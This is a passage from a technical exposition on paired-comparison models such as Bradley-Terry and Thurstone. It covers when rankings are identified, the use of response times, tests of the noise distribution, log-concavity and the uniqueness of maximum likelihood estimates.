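For Bradley-Terry, F⁻¹(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the star, c has odds of 4 to 1 against the hub and b has odds of 7 to 3. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 12 to 7 for c over b, or a probability of 63%. For Thurstone, F⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, with the standard deviation of the noise difference as the unit. The gaps to the hub are 0.842 for c and 0.524 for b, and the difference of 0.317 gives a probability of 62%. The two probabilities are nearly the same, and the models had to agree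 on the order because both have common noise.

On a path they need not agree on the order. Let the compared pairs be a with z, z with w, and w with b, and let the exact probabilities be

- a beats z: 0.75
- z beats w: 0.75
- b beats w: 0.905

Symmetry implies that a ranks above z, z above w, and b above w. Common noise also implies that b ranks above z, because b is chosen over w more often than z is. The remaining pair is a and b, which have not been compared with each other or with a common alternative.

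Under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or 1.099, and two such gaps put a 2.197 above w. A probability of 0.905 puts b 2.254 above w, so b ranks above a by 0.057. Under Thurstone, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.674, which puts a 1.349 above w. Since b is only 1.311 above w, a ranks above b by 0.038. Both models fit the same exact probabilities perfectly but rank a and b in opposite orders.

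The distance from a to w is twice the gap that corresponds to a probability of 0.75, whatever F is. The distance from b to w is 2.05 times that gap if F is logistic and 1.94 times if F is normal, because the normal distribution has thinner tails and reaches high probabilities sooner. So b ranks above a under Bradley-Terry but below a under Thurstone. In terms of probabilities, a should beat w 90.0% of the time according to Bradley-Terry and 91.1% according to Thurstone, and b's 90.5% lies between the two.

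This example is close, as each model gives its favourite at most a 52% chance of winning. Other noise distributions can give much larger differences. With a very heavy-tailed Cauchy noise difference, a would beat w 85% of the time, and b would beat a about 79% of the time. If F can be any strictly increasing symmetric choice function, a's chance against w can lie anywhere between 75% and 100%. So whenever b beats w more than 75% of the time but not always, the data don't determine the order of a and b. Comparing a with w would settle it whatever F is, because a and b would then share an opponent.

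### Response times in place of missing pairs

When a missing comparison can no longer be made but the dataset includes how long each choice took, these times can replace some of the assumptions about noise, provided that choices are faster when the gap between the noisy utilities is larger.

Krajbich, Oud and Fehr argued in 2014, before the idea was proved, that if someone chooses z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x is probably better than y, because the slow choice suggests that x is closer in value to z. When choices are noisy, however, each pair has a distribution of decision times, and it isn't obvious which statistic of that distribution to compare.

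Mean and median times can both mislead. Suppose x is better than z by 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 10, and y is better than z by 2, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Let the time in seconds be one divided by the size of the noisy gap. The median time is about 0.14 seconds for x's wins and 0.49 seconds for y's wins, which suggests that x is much further above z than y is. The large noise makes x's wins quick, but x also loses quickly almost as often.

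Theorem 2 of *Time Will Tell* uses a percentile of response times to rank two alternatives that were never compared with each other. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani restate it in the form published in 2021. Suppose x beats z with probability p > 1/2, and let θ(x, z) be the response time within which a share 1/(2p) of x's wins occur. If x and y each beat z more than half the time, the one with the shorter θ has the higher utility.

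To prove this, let v be the true gap between x and z. Because the noise is symmetric, the noisy gap exceeds v half the time. In each of these choices x wins, and these are its fastest wins because larger gaps give faster choices. They are half of all choices, so they make up a share 1/(2p) of x's wins, where p is the probability that x wins. The slowest of them has a noisy gap of v, so θ(x, z) is the time that a choice with a gap of v takes. The same reasoning applies to y and z. If gap and time are related in the same way for both pairs, the pair with the shorter θ has the larger gap.

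In the example with unequal noise, x beats z 54% of the time and y beats z 98% of the time. The relevant times are the 93rd percentile of x's wins, which is 1 second, and the 51st percentile of y's wins, which is 0.5 seconds, so y ranks above x. The percentile to use moves towards the slowest win as the win rate approaches one half, and towards the median as it approaches one. If x and y both usually lose to z, one uses the times of z's wins instead, and the alternative that z beats more slowly ranks higher. If one usually beats z and the other usually loses to it, those majorities already determine their order.

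The 2018 working paper by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues uses a different percentile, (1 − p)/p. By symmetry, the noisy gap exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, so the response time at this percentile is the one for a gap of 2v, and it ranks the alternatives the same way.

Under symmetric noise, response times can replace the common-noise assumption. They can also contradict it. Suppose again that a, b and c in the star have win rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, and that time is one divided by the gap. If Bradley-Terry is true, θ is 2.47 seconds for a, 1.18 for b and 0.72 for c, so the order is c, b, a. In the other explanation, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 and unequal noise, θ is 0.33 seconds for a, 0.5 for b and 1 for c, so the order is a, b, c. Choice probabilities alone could not distinguish these two cases.

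Theorem 3 combines response times with common noise of unknown shape, and it predicts the exact choice probability for a pair that never met. Suppose that x and y both beat z, and x does so at least as often. First find θ(y, z), the time that corresponds to the gap between y and z. Then count how often x beats z within that time, as a share of all choices between x and z. That share is the probability that x beats y:

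P(x beats y) = P(x beats z within time θ(y, z)).

x beats z within that time exactly when the noisy gap between x and z exceeds u_y − u_z. With common noise, this has probability F((u_x − u_z) − (u_y − u_z)) = F(u_x − u_y). We can therefore find F(u_x − u_y) from the speed of x's wins against z, without a formula for F.

Theorem 3 also lets us rank a and b on the path where Bradley-Terry and Thurstone disagreed. Because a and w have both met z, the theorem predicts how often a would beat w, and we can compare that with b's 90.5%. The calculation uses z's wins because a and w are on opposite sides of z. We find the time by which z completes two thirds of its wins over w, then count how often z beats a within that time. If this happens in fewer than 9.5% of their comparisons, a ranks above b, and if it happens in more, b ranks above a. Bradley-Terry implies 10.0% and Thurstone 8.9%. With real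 data, this percentage would have to be estimated very precisely. Even after 10,000 comparisons its standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, and each model's figure is only about half a point from the threshold.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested Theorem 2 on the two lottery experiments used to study majority cycles. In the larger one, each person compared one lottery with eight others, so the comparisons formed a star. The researchers used those eight pairs to rank all the lotteries and predict choices in twelve further pairs. In the smaller experiment, each of the five lotteries was the hub in turn. The method correctly predicted 76% of the held-out choices in the larger experiment and 72% in the smaller one. Standard parametric methods, given the same choices, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%.

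It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the response times. The parametric methods calculate the utility of every lottery from a single risk parameter for each person, whereas Theorem 2 lets each lottery take any place in the ranking, and some of the advantage may come from that freedom. Ranking the lotteries by how often they beat the hub would be a useful benchmark, because it gives the same freedom but ignores time. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assumed common noise and used Theorem 3 to predict choice proportions, the advantage disappeared, although no single parametric model beat the method in both experiments.

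Theorems 2 and 3 also need a stronger assumption about response times than ranking a single pair does. They compare times from different pairs, so a utility gap of a given size must lead to the same response time in every pair. If one handwriting specimen is a page long and another is a single line, the teacher will take longer on the page regardless of preference. Random delays can also shift θ by different amounts in different pairs, even though they don't invalidate the single-pair test when the noise is symmetric.

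Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, faced the same difficulty when using human judgments to train AI systems, because some people are faster than others. Their method compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one person. In simulations in which speed varied between groups, it performed as well as a Bradley-Terry model that ignored response times, with 61% to 83% as much data. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2026), in *Time is knowledge*, give a general account of what response times can reveal about quantities that are not observed directly, such as strength of preference, willingness to pay and happiness.

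### Shared features

So far, the alternatives' utilities have been unrelated. If utilities depend on features that the alternatives share, even a disconnected comparison graph can be enough to determine a ranking. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) studies Bradley-Terry models in which utility is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.

In one example, there are four alternatives and two features, each either present or absent. Alternative 1 has neither feature, 2 has both, 3 has only the second and 4 has only the first. Only 1 and 2 are compared, and 3 and 4, so no comparison links the two pairs. The utility gap between 2 and 1 is the sum of the two feature weights, and the gap between 4 and 3 is the first weight minus the second, so the two gaps determine both weights. With logistic noise, if 2 beats 1 with probability 0.8 and 4 beats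 3 with probability 2/3, the sum is 1.386 and the difference is 0.693, which gives weights of 1.040 and 0.347. The full order from best to worst is 2, 4, 3, 1, and alternative 4 should beat alternative 1 74% of the time, although the two were never compared.

In general, the weights can be recovered if every change to them would alter at least one gap within a connected part of the graph. Li and Xu express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the features and the graph. If both comparisons in the example had depended only on the sum of the two weights, the condition would have failed and the weights would have remained unknown.

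The ranking across the two halves depends on the assumption that the listed features fully determine utility. If alternative 4 also has some merit of its own, that merit is wrongly attributed to the features when 4 is compared with 3, and the error carries over to the other half. Another model that Li and Xu discuss allows for such merit by giving each alternative an individual score in addition to its features. But those scores can absorb any shift in utility between separate parts of the graph, so ranking all the alternatives again requires a connected graph.

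## Whether comparisons can reveal the shape of the noise

If F is known, we can convert choice probabilities into utility gaps, but a wrong F gives the wrong gaps. Whether the data can reveal this error depends on whether the comparison graph contains a cycle, a route along edges that returns to its start without repeating an edge.

### Cycles and the shape of F

On a connected graph without cycles, such as a path or a star, every continuous and strictly increasing F fits the probabilities exactly, so more data on the same pairs cannot reveal which F is correct. To fit a given F, we can assign one alternative a utility of zero and work outwards. Only one edge connects each new alternative to those that already have utilities, so we can set its utility using F⁻¹ without contradicting any other comparison. This is why Bradley-Terry and Thurstone could fit the same path perfectly in the previous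 section while ranking its two ends in opposite orders.

One more edge closes a cycle. The other edges already determine the gap between its two alternatives, so the new probability can disagree with F. As the previous section noted, the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. In a triangle, this means that

F⁻¹(P(a beats b)) + F⁻¹(P(b beats c)) + F⁻¹(P(c beats a)) = 0.

A connected graph with n alternatives and m compared pairs imposes m − n + 1 separate restrictions. This is 4,851 if all pairs of 100 alternatives have been compared, and zero if the graph is a star.

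Suppose a beats b with probability 0.75 and b beats c with probability 0.75. As on the path in the previous section, Bradley-Terry then predicts that a beats c with probability 0.900, and Thurstone predicts 0.911. If the noise difference has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, the prediction is 0.875. The biologist Richard Dawkins reached the same figure in 1969 with a model in which an animal picks an option once its excitation passes that option's threshold. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that all three models fit Dawkins's own pairwise data very well.

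It takes a lot of data to tell such predictions apart. Suppose we already know the first two probabilities exactly and want to decide between 0.900 and 0.911 for a against c. After n comparisons, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.3/√n. A test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs the difference of 0.0113 to equal 2.80 standard errors, so

n = (2.80 × 0.3 / 0.0113)² ≈ 5,500.

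If we also have to estimate the other two probabilities, we need around 10,000 comparisons of each pair. Separating Bradley-Terry from the Laplace model takes fewer comparisons, about 1,100 of a with c.

Close contests provide almost no information about the shape of the noise. Any smooth F is nearly a straight line around zero, so doubling a small utility gap roughly doubles the amount by which the probability exceeds one half, regardless of F's shape farther from zero. If the first two probabilities are 0.6 instead of 0.75, Bradley-Terry predicts 0.692 and Thurstone 0.694, and it would take more than 700,000 comparisons to distinguish them. If the first two probabilities are 0.9, the predictions are 0.988 and 0.995, and fewer than 2,000 comparisons are enough.

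### Restrictions that hold for every F

If a beat c with probability 0.95, neither Bradley-Terry nor Thurstone would fit the triangle, but some other F would. With only three alternatives, a model with an unknown F rules out very little. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) states that three alternatives fit a common-noise model whenever they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c.

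Their claim needs a correction for ties. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) gives an example in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 2/3. These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, but no strictly increasing F can produce them. Since b and c do equally well against a, they would need equal utility, and then b would beat c only half the time. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 2/3, a strictly increasing F requires a to beat c with probability greater than 2/3.

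Some triangles do rule out every F. Suppose again that specimens A and B are copies of the same sentence and C is a different text. The teacher might prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C only 70% of the time, because A and B are easy to compare and C is hard to compare with either. Under common noise, A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of empirical cases in which strong transitivity fails like this but a weaker version still holds. No choice of F makes a common-noise model fit these cases, because the noise has to differ between pairs.

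With four alternatives, common noise can fail even if every triangle passes. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are

- a beats b: 0.70
- c beats d: 0.60
- a beats c: 0.75
- b beats d: 0.80

The first two imply that the gap from a to b is larger than the gap from c to d. Adding the gap from b to c to both makes the gap from a to c larger than the gap from b to d. But a beats c less often than b beats d, so no F fits. Davidson and Marschak call the underlying rule the quadruple condition: if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d.

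For a finite set of n alternatives, there is also a complete check. We list all pairs in order of their probabilities and check whether any utilities put the gaps in the same order. This gives n(n − 1)/2 inequalities in n unknowns. If the inequalities have a solution, they usually have many, each with different spacings between the utilities and a different F. Comparisons among a finite set of alternatives can therefore narrow down the shape of F but not determine it.

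### Debreu's theorem

Comparisons can reveal the shape of the noise if the alternatives are rich enough to produce every intermediate probability. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave two conditions that together guarantee a common-noise model with a strictly increasing F. The first is the quadruple condition. The second is solvability, which requires that if q lies between the probability that a beats b and the probability that a beats c, then a beats some alternative e with probability exactly q. Lotteries with freely adjustable prizes might satisfy solvability, but a league of twenty football teams cannot.

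Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, examines whether each condition is necessary. Every common-noise model with a strictly increasing F satisfies the quadruple condition, but Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the condition alone does not guarantee such a model. Solvability is not necessary, because F can jump at zero, so that even the slightest advantage gives a win rate above 75%. Strong transitivity cannot replace the quadruple condition. In Ryan's counterexample, win rates increase with the utility gap but stop rising at 75%, so two unequal alternatives can do equally well against a much weaker third one.

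Davidson and Marschak report an early version of Debreu's result with an additional continuity condition, and state that the utilities are then unique apart from origin and unit. F is therefore unique apart from its unit. We can measure F by repeated halving, in which we choose a and c and look for a midpoint b that loses to a exactly as often as it beats c. In the triangle above, b is such a midpoint, so F equals 0.75 at half the gap from a to c. The probability that a beats c gives F at the full gap, and a midpoint between a and b gives F at a quarter of the gap. F remains unknown beyond the largest gap in the set.

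The method also works only when choice probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Davidson and Marschak note that people always prefer six cents to five and always prefer $5,000 to nothing. Their definition of utility would make the two utility differences equal, which they call "intuitively absurd".

### From the noise difference to the noise itself

Knowing F does not determine how the noise of a single alternative is distributed. Yellott studied models in which the alternatives' noises are independent and identically distributed, and F is continuous and strictly increasing over the whole line. Two such models allow exactly the same sets of pairwise probabilities if and only if their choice functions F are the same up to a change of unit.

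The proof uses the triangle. If F and G always predict the same third probability from the other two, then the function H = G⁻¹(F(·)), which converts gaps under F into gaps under G, satisfies

H(x + y) = H(x) + H(y).

The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin, so H just changes the unit. The theorem concerns all the probabilities that each model allows, for any utilities. One dataset may therefore not distinguish two models, and no dataset can if the graph has no cycles.

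F determines the noise in some cases but not in others. If F is normal, each alternative's noise must also be normal, by a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936. Thurstone had assumed this in 1927, and Yellott remarks that the same assumption would have been wrong or unproven for almost any other distribution. A logistic F can come from Gumbel noise, its mirror image, or a distribution that R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. If the noises need not be independent, F cannot determine them, because adding the same random amount to every alternative's noise changes no choice.

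Choices from larger sets reveal more about the noise. Yellott proves that the choice probabilities for sets of every size determine the noise distribution apart from its location and scale. Sets of up to three are enough if the characteristic function of the noise, which is the Fourier transform of its distribution, is never zero. Normal and Gumbel noise both meet this condition, so McFadden's result that Luce's rule requires Gumbel noise needs only pairs and triples. Yellott's 1977 conjecture that the condition was unnecessary is false, because a later note by Yellott gives two different noise distributions that produce the same probabilities for all choices among three alternatives.

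Another of Yellott's results suggests a direct test for Gumbel noise. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Within this class of models, only Gumbel noise keeps it the same for every number of copies and any utilities. Each extra serving adds another draw of the noise, and only the highest draw for each drink matters. If the noise has an upper limit, the highest draws all approach it as the number of copies grows, so the probability of choosing the drink with the highest utility approaches one.

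### A statistical test for a given F

With real win counts, the gaps around a cycle almost never sum to exactly zero. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Their null hypothesis is that, for a given F, some set of utilities gives the correct probability for every compared pair. To measure how far the true probabilities are from satisfying it, they find the utilities that fit best, add up the squared errors in the probabilities, take the square root and divide by n. When every pair has been compared, the result is roughly the typical error per pair.

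The test splits the comparisons of each pair in half. It fits the utilities to the first half by maximum likelihood, then uses the second half to estimate the squared errors of that fit. If i wins Z out of k comparisons, the square of Z/k overestimates the squared probability on average, so Makur and Singh use Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is correct on average. For two comparisons of equally matched alternatives, the squared probability is 0.25, but the first formula averages 0.375. They reject F if the sum of the estimated squared errors exceeds a threshold. In practice, they set the threshold by simulating data from the type of model they fitted and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting sums.

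If every pair meets k times, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of alternatives therefore halves this threshold, because each new alternative closes many cycles. On a single large cycle, the guarantee for Makur and Singh's test is also 1/√(nk), but the measure of departure divides by n even though few pairs have met, so the same departure per pair gives a smaller value. In terms of the typical departure per compared pair, the guarantee is only of order 1/√k and does not improve with n. Makur and Singh's lower bound for the cycle is smaller, at 1/(n√k), so the best possible threshold is still unknown. These results require probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, and conditions on F that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both meet.

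The test also works on a disconnected graph. We cannot estimate all the utility gaps there, but the cycles within each part still restrict F. However, the test can reject the model for reasons unrelated to the shape of F. Makur and Singh count "i against j" and "j against i" as separate comparisons, so an advantage for whichever option comes first also violates the model. With such data, the test can reject the model even on a graph without cycles.

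They applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models. They took the 5 to 21 models that appeared most often and repeated the test with many random splits of the data. Under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups, and about 60% did for 21 models. They suggest that groups of about nine allow accurate modelling. But the splits reuse the same votes, so the rejections are not independent. A test on more models can also detect smaller errors. Since Bradley-Terry and Thurstone fail in much the same way, the cause may well be answer order or differences between voters rather than the choice between a logistic and a normal curve.

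### Measuring gaps with a covariate

So far, each pair has had one fixed probability. Even a single pair can reveal the shape of F if a measured circumstance shifts the probability from one comparison to the next. For example, two runners might race repeatedly, with the first given a head start x that is negative when the second runner gets it. If the first runner's utility exceeds the second's by v, in the same unit as x, the first runner wins with probability F(v + x). Plotting the win rate against x traces out F. If the noise is symmetric and F is strictly increasing around zero, the runners are evenly matched only at x = −v, so finding that head start gives v.

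Statisticians call such a measured circumstance a covariate. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, use one to estimate the utilities of many alternatives without specifying F. Their model adds the effects of covariates, such as playing at home, to the utility gap. One covariate has to play the part of the head start, and it must satisfy three conditions:

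- It varies continuously and has a positive effect, which they set to 1 to fix the unit.
- Its range is wide enough to offset any combination of utility gap, other covariates and noise.
- The noise is independent of the covariates and averages zero.

The estimator gives each race a score. Suppose the head start x is equally likely to take any value between −5 and 5. A win with a negative head start scores +10, a loss with a positive head start scores −10, and all other results score 0. The average score equals v. To show this, fix the noise difference at ε, so that the first runner wins exactly when x exceeds ε − v. If ε − v is negative, the runner scores +10 when x falls between ε − v and 0. This happens with probability (v − ε)/10, so the average score is v − ε. If ε − v is positive, the runner scores −10 when x falls between 0 and ε − v, and the average score is again v − ε. Since ε averages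 zero, the overall average is v. When head starts are not uniformly distributed, Song and colleagues divide by an estimate of their density.

This calculation uses only the mean of the noise, so unlike the majority rule, it does not require the noise to be symmetric. Song and colleagues' simulations include noise from a skewed, mean-zero mixture of two normal distributions, and the estimator behaves much as it does with normal noise.

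A counterexample shows why the covariate's range matters. Let the noise be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the head start lie only between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2. The runner with the head start then always wins, whether the utility gap is 1 or 0.5, so the data cannot distinguish these gaps. If the head start can take any value between −5 and 5, some races are close enough to reveal the gap.

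A suitable covariate may be hard to find outside an experiment. Whether a team plays at home has only two values. A team's winning rate in the previous season is closer to continuous, but better teams tend to have higher rates. This conflicts with the estimator, which uses one density for all pairs and so assumes that the head start is unrelated to who is competing. An experimenter who can assign head starts at random avoids this problem.

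Leaving F unspecified also requires a lot of data. Song and colleagues prove uniform consistency as the number of alternatives grows, for a complete comparison graph in which every pair meets a fixed number of times. In their simulation with 51 alternatives, one comparison per pair and normal noise, the estimated utilities had standard deviations of about 0.35, although the true utilities spanned only 0.78. Three comparisons per pair reduced the standard deviations to about 0.21.

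*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) instead keeps the Gumbel noise of Plackett-Luce and lets covariates affect utility through an unknown function. With the noise distribution known, a connected comparison graph is again enough for identification, provided that the covariates vary independently across alternatives and comparisons and have a density bounded away from zero and infinity.

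## Log-concave noise and the uniqueness of the estimate

If we know F, we can turn exact probabilities into utilities, but real win counts rarely fit any set of utilities exactly. Suppose the teacher compares each pair of specimens ten times, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C seven times each. Under Bradley-Terry, utility gaps that give 70% for the first two pairs would give A an 84% chance of beating C. We therefore usually choose the best-fitting utilities by maximum likelihood, which can give one set of utilities, several or none, depending on the noise and the results.

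### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability it gives to the observed results. If comparisons are independent and i has beaten j w_ij times, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ(u) = Σ w_ij · log F(u_i − u_j),

where the sum runs over all winners i and losers j. Maximum likelihood chooses the utilities that make ℓ as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum and leaves the location of the maximum unchanged.

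For Bradley-Terry, the derivatives of ℓ are zero when each alternative's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example, A has 14 wins, B has 10 and C has 6. By symmetry, B lies halfway between the others, and the gap d between neighbours satisfies F(d) + F(2d) = 1.4, which gives d = 0.576. In the fitted model, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% and A beats C 76%. The expected count for each pair differs from the actual count by 0.6 wins, but each alternative's total matches.

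Zermelo's 1929 paper already gave a way to calculate such estimates. We start with any positive strengths, then repeatedly replace each strength s_i by

W_i / Σ N_ij/(s_i + s_j),

where W_i is the number of wins for i and N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Starting from strengths of 1, the first round gives 1.4, 1 and 0.6 for A, B and C, and the second gives 1.53, 0.96 and 0.53. The ratio of A's strength to B's goes from 1 to 1.4 to 1.59 and approaches 1.78, which corresponds to the gap of 0.576. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that this method belongs to a large family of algorithms in which no step ever lowers the likelihood. But an algorithm that only climbs can stop on a minor peak, so it helps to know that there is only one.

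### Concave log-likelihoods

A function is concave if its graph never lies below the line segment joining any two of its points. If ℓ is concave, every point between two maximisers is also a maximiser, so ℓ can have a flat top but not two separate peaks. The graph of a strictly concave function lies above the segment everywhere between its endpoints, so the function has at most one maximiser. Adding the same number to every utility never changes ℓ, so we fix one utility at zero before asking whether the maximiser is unique.

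Each term of the log-likelihood ℓ is a count multiplied by log F at the difference between two utilities. If F is log-concave, meaning that log F is concave, each term is concave in the utilities, because the difference is linear in them and the count is nonnegative. The log-likelihood is the sum of these terms, so it is concave for any results.

Han and colleagues use the same idea for comparisons with more than two outcomes, such as goal margins or ratings on a scale. In these comparisons, the probability or density of each outcome must be log-concave in the utility gap.

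### From the noise of each alternative to F

Researchers usually make assumptions about the noise of single alternatives. A density f is log-concave if, for any two points x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ f(x)^λ · f(y)^(1−λ).

If a density is log-concave, its value at the midpoint of an interval is at least the geometric mean of its values at the two ends. For a smooth positive density f, this means that f′/f never increases.

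We first need the density of the noise difference. If the noises of i and j are independent with densities f_i and f_j, the density of ε_j − ε_i at d is

h(d) = ∫ f_j(x + d) · f_i(x) dx.

The function inside the integral is a product of log-concave functions, so it is log-concave in x and d together. By Prékopa's theorem, integrating out one variable of a log-concave function leaves a log-concave function, so h is log-concave. Saumard and Wellner (2014) give two proofs of the theorem in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*. The two noises can have different distributions, and they can even depend on each other if their joint density is log-concave, so the result covers the correlated normal impressions in Thurstone's general law.

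The next step goes from the density of the noise difference to its cumulative distribution, F. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, gives a short argument. Write f for the density of the noise difference, and assume that it is smooth and positive everywhere. Because f′/f never increases, its value at x is no larger than its value at any earlier point t. Hence

(f′(x)/f(x)) · F(x) ≤ ∫ (f′(t)/f(t)) · f(t) dt = f(x),

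where the integral runs over all t up to x. Multiplying by f(x) gives f′(x)·F(x) ≤ f(x)², which is exactly the condition for the second derivative of log F to be zero or negative.

The likelihood requires only that F be log-concave, which can hold even when the density is not log-concave. This can happen when the teacher favours the specimen on the left and we pool comparisons made in both orders, which gives a mixture of two shifted distributions. Zou notes that sums of log-concave functions, unlike products, are not always log-concave. If each part is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the mixture density is log-concave as long as the bias is at most 1. With a bias of 1.1, the density dips slightly in the middle, but F is still log-concave. With a bias of 1.5, F is not log-concave either.

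Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) prove in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* that the log-likelihood of full rankings is also concave if each alternative's noise is independent and has a log-concave density of fixed shape. The ranking A, B, C means that A's noisy value exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's. Both conditions are linear in the utilities and noises, so the ranking's probability is again log-concave in the utilities, by a result of Prékopa's. The shape can differ between alternatives. For example, each can have normal noise with a different known spread.

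### Strict log-concavity

To rule out a flat top, we need strict log-concavity at every step. Mathematicians already knew that adding independent noises preserves ordinary log-concavity, and also a stronger version in which the density is a normal density multiplied by a log-concave function. Zhao and Xia could not find the corresponding result for strict log-concavity in the literature, so they proved it. Their theorem says that if f and g are continuous and strictly log-concave, then so is their convolution

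h(y) = ∫ f(y − x) · g(x) dx.

Since subtracting a noise is the same as adding its mirror image, the theorem also covers the noise difference.

The proof is by contradiction. We already know that h is log-concave, so if it is not strictly log-concave, there must be two points y₁ and y₂ with a midpoint m at which

h(m) = √(h(y₁)·h(y₂)).

Each of these three values of h is the area under a curve: f(y₁ − x)·g(x), f(m − x)·g(x) or f(y₂ − x)·g(x). Serge Dubuc showed in 1977 that the areas can satisfy this equation only if the three curves are copies of one another, apart from a sideways shift and a change of height. Because f is strictly log-concave, the shift b must be exactly half the distance between y₁ and y₂. The two factors of f then cancel, which leaves

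g(x) = a · g(x + b)

for almost every x, with a constant a. So g would have to change by the same factor over every step of length b, as an exponential function does. For a strictly log-concave g, that factor keeps changing, so the equation is impossible.

If the density is strictly log-concave, Zou's inequality is also strict, so F is strictly log-concave. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) shows that strictly log-concave noise gives strictly log-concave choice probabilities in a wider class of models, where the response can have more than two categories.

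### A connected comparison graph

Strict log-concavity of F makes the maximiser unique only if the comparison graph is connected. If the graph is disconnected, we can add the same constant to all the utilities in one component without changing ℓ, as we could with exact probabilities.

Suppose the graph is connected and two sets of utilities both maximise ℓ. If they differ by more than a common shift, at least one compared pair has a different utility gap in each set. When the two sets are averaged, that pair's term in ℓ is strictly greater than the average of its two original values, and every other term is at least the average of its own. The averaged utilities would therefore have a higher likelihood than either maximiser, a contradiction.

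Theorem 4 in Zhao and Xia's paper states that the likelihood is strictly log-concave exactly when the graph is connected. They state it for noise with a strictly log-concave cumulative distribution function, but the proof uses strictly log-concave densities, and the weaker condition is not enough. Noise with a thin left tail and a heavy right tail can have a strictly log-concave distribution function. The difference between two draws of such noise has heavy tails on both sides, so its distribution function F is not log-concave.

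### Unbeaten alternatives and Ford's condition

A strictly concave function has at most one maximiser, but it may have none. Bradley-Terry gives no finite estimate for an alternative that has won every comparison, just as it gave none for specimen C, which lost every comparison in an earlier example. Suppose the teacher adds specimen D, and D wins all three of its comparisons with A. If D's utility exceeds A's by d, these results contribute a factor of F(d)³ to the likelihood. Under Bradley-Terry, this factor is 0.125 at d = 0, 0.68 at d = 2 and 0.98 at d = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. A program will stop when the improvement becomes small enough, so the utility it reports for D depends on its stopping rule.

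The same thing happens if a group of alternatives wins every comparison with the rest. Hunter, following a 1957 paper by Lester Ford Jr., points out that doubling the strength of every alternative in the group then always raises the likelihood. Ford's condition rules this out by requiring that, however we divide the alternatives into two non-empty groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Equivalently, the outcome graph must be strongly connected, meaning we can get from any alternative to any other by following the arrows. Ford proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite Bradley-Terry estimate, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recounts.

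Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the same condition keeps the maximisers bounded for other noise distributions, including ones that are not log-concave. Their argument is easiest to see with pairwise data. If all utilities are equal, m comparisons have a likelihood of 2^(−m). A maximiser must do at least as well, so it has to give every observed result a probability of at least 2^(−m). Suppose A has beaten B, B has beaten C, and C has beaten A, once each. Each result then has a probability of at least 1/8, and under Bradley-Terry no winner can be more than ln 7, or 1.95, below the loser. Because arrows lead from every specimen to every other, these limits bound all the gaps in both directions. (The actual estimate makes the three utilities equal.)

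This circle satisfies Ford's condition even though no specimen has both won and lost against the same opponent. In many datasets, a simpler check is enough. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses the fact that if each member of every compared pair has beaten the other at least once, the outcome graph is strongly connected whenever the comparison graph is connected.

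*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) emphasises that we can check Ford's condition only after the comparisons, because it depends on their results. A later section discusses how many comparisons make the condition likely to hold.

When the condition fails, part of the estimate may still be usable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* relates the failure to separation in logistic regression, where some combination of the explanatory variables predicts certain outcomes perfectly. Some fitted probabilities then equal 1, while others stay below 1. Suppose the football clubs in the first division win every cup match against clubs in the second, but results within each division are mixed enough to satisfy Ford's condition. The fitted gap between the divisions grows without limit, but the gaps within each division converge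 to finite values. We can rank all the clubs, although we cannot estimate how far apart the divisions are.

Researchers can also get a finite estimate by bounding the utilities, as Makur and Singh do in their test of F. The estimate for an unbeaten alternative then lies at the edge of the allowed range, so it mostly reflects the researchers' choice of bounds.

### Which noise distributions are log-concave

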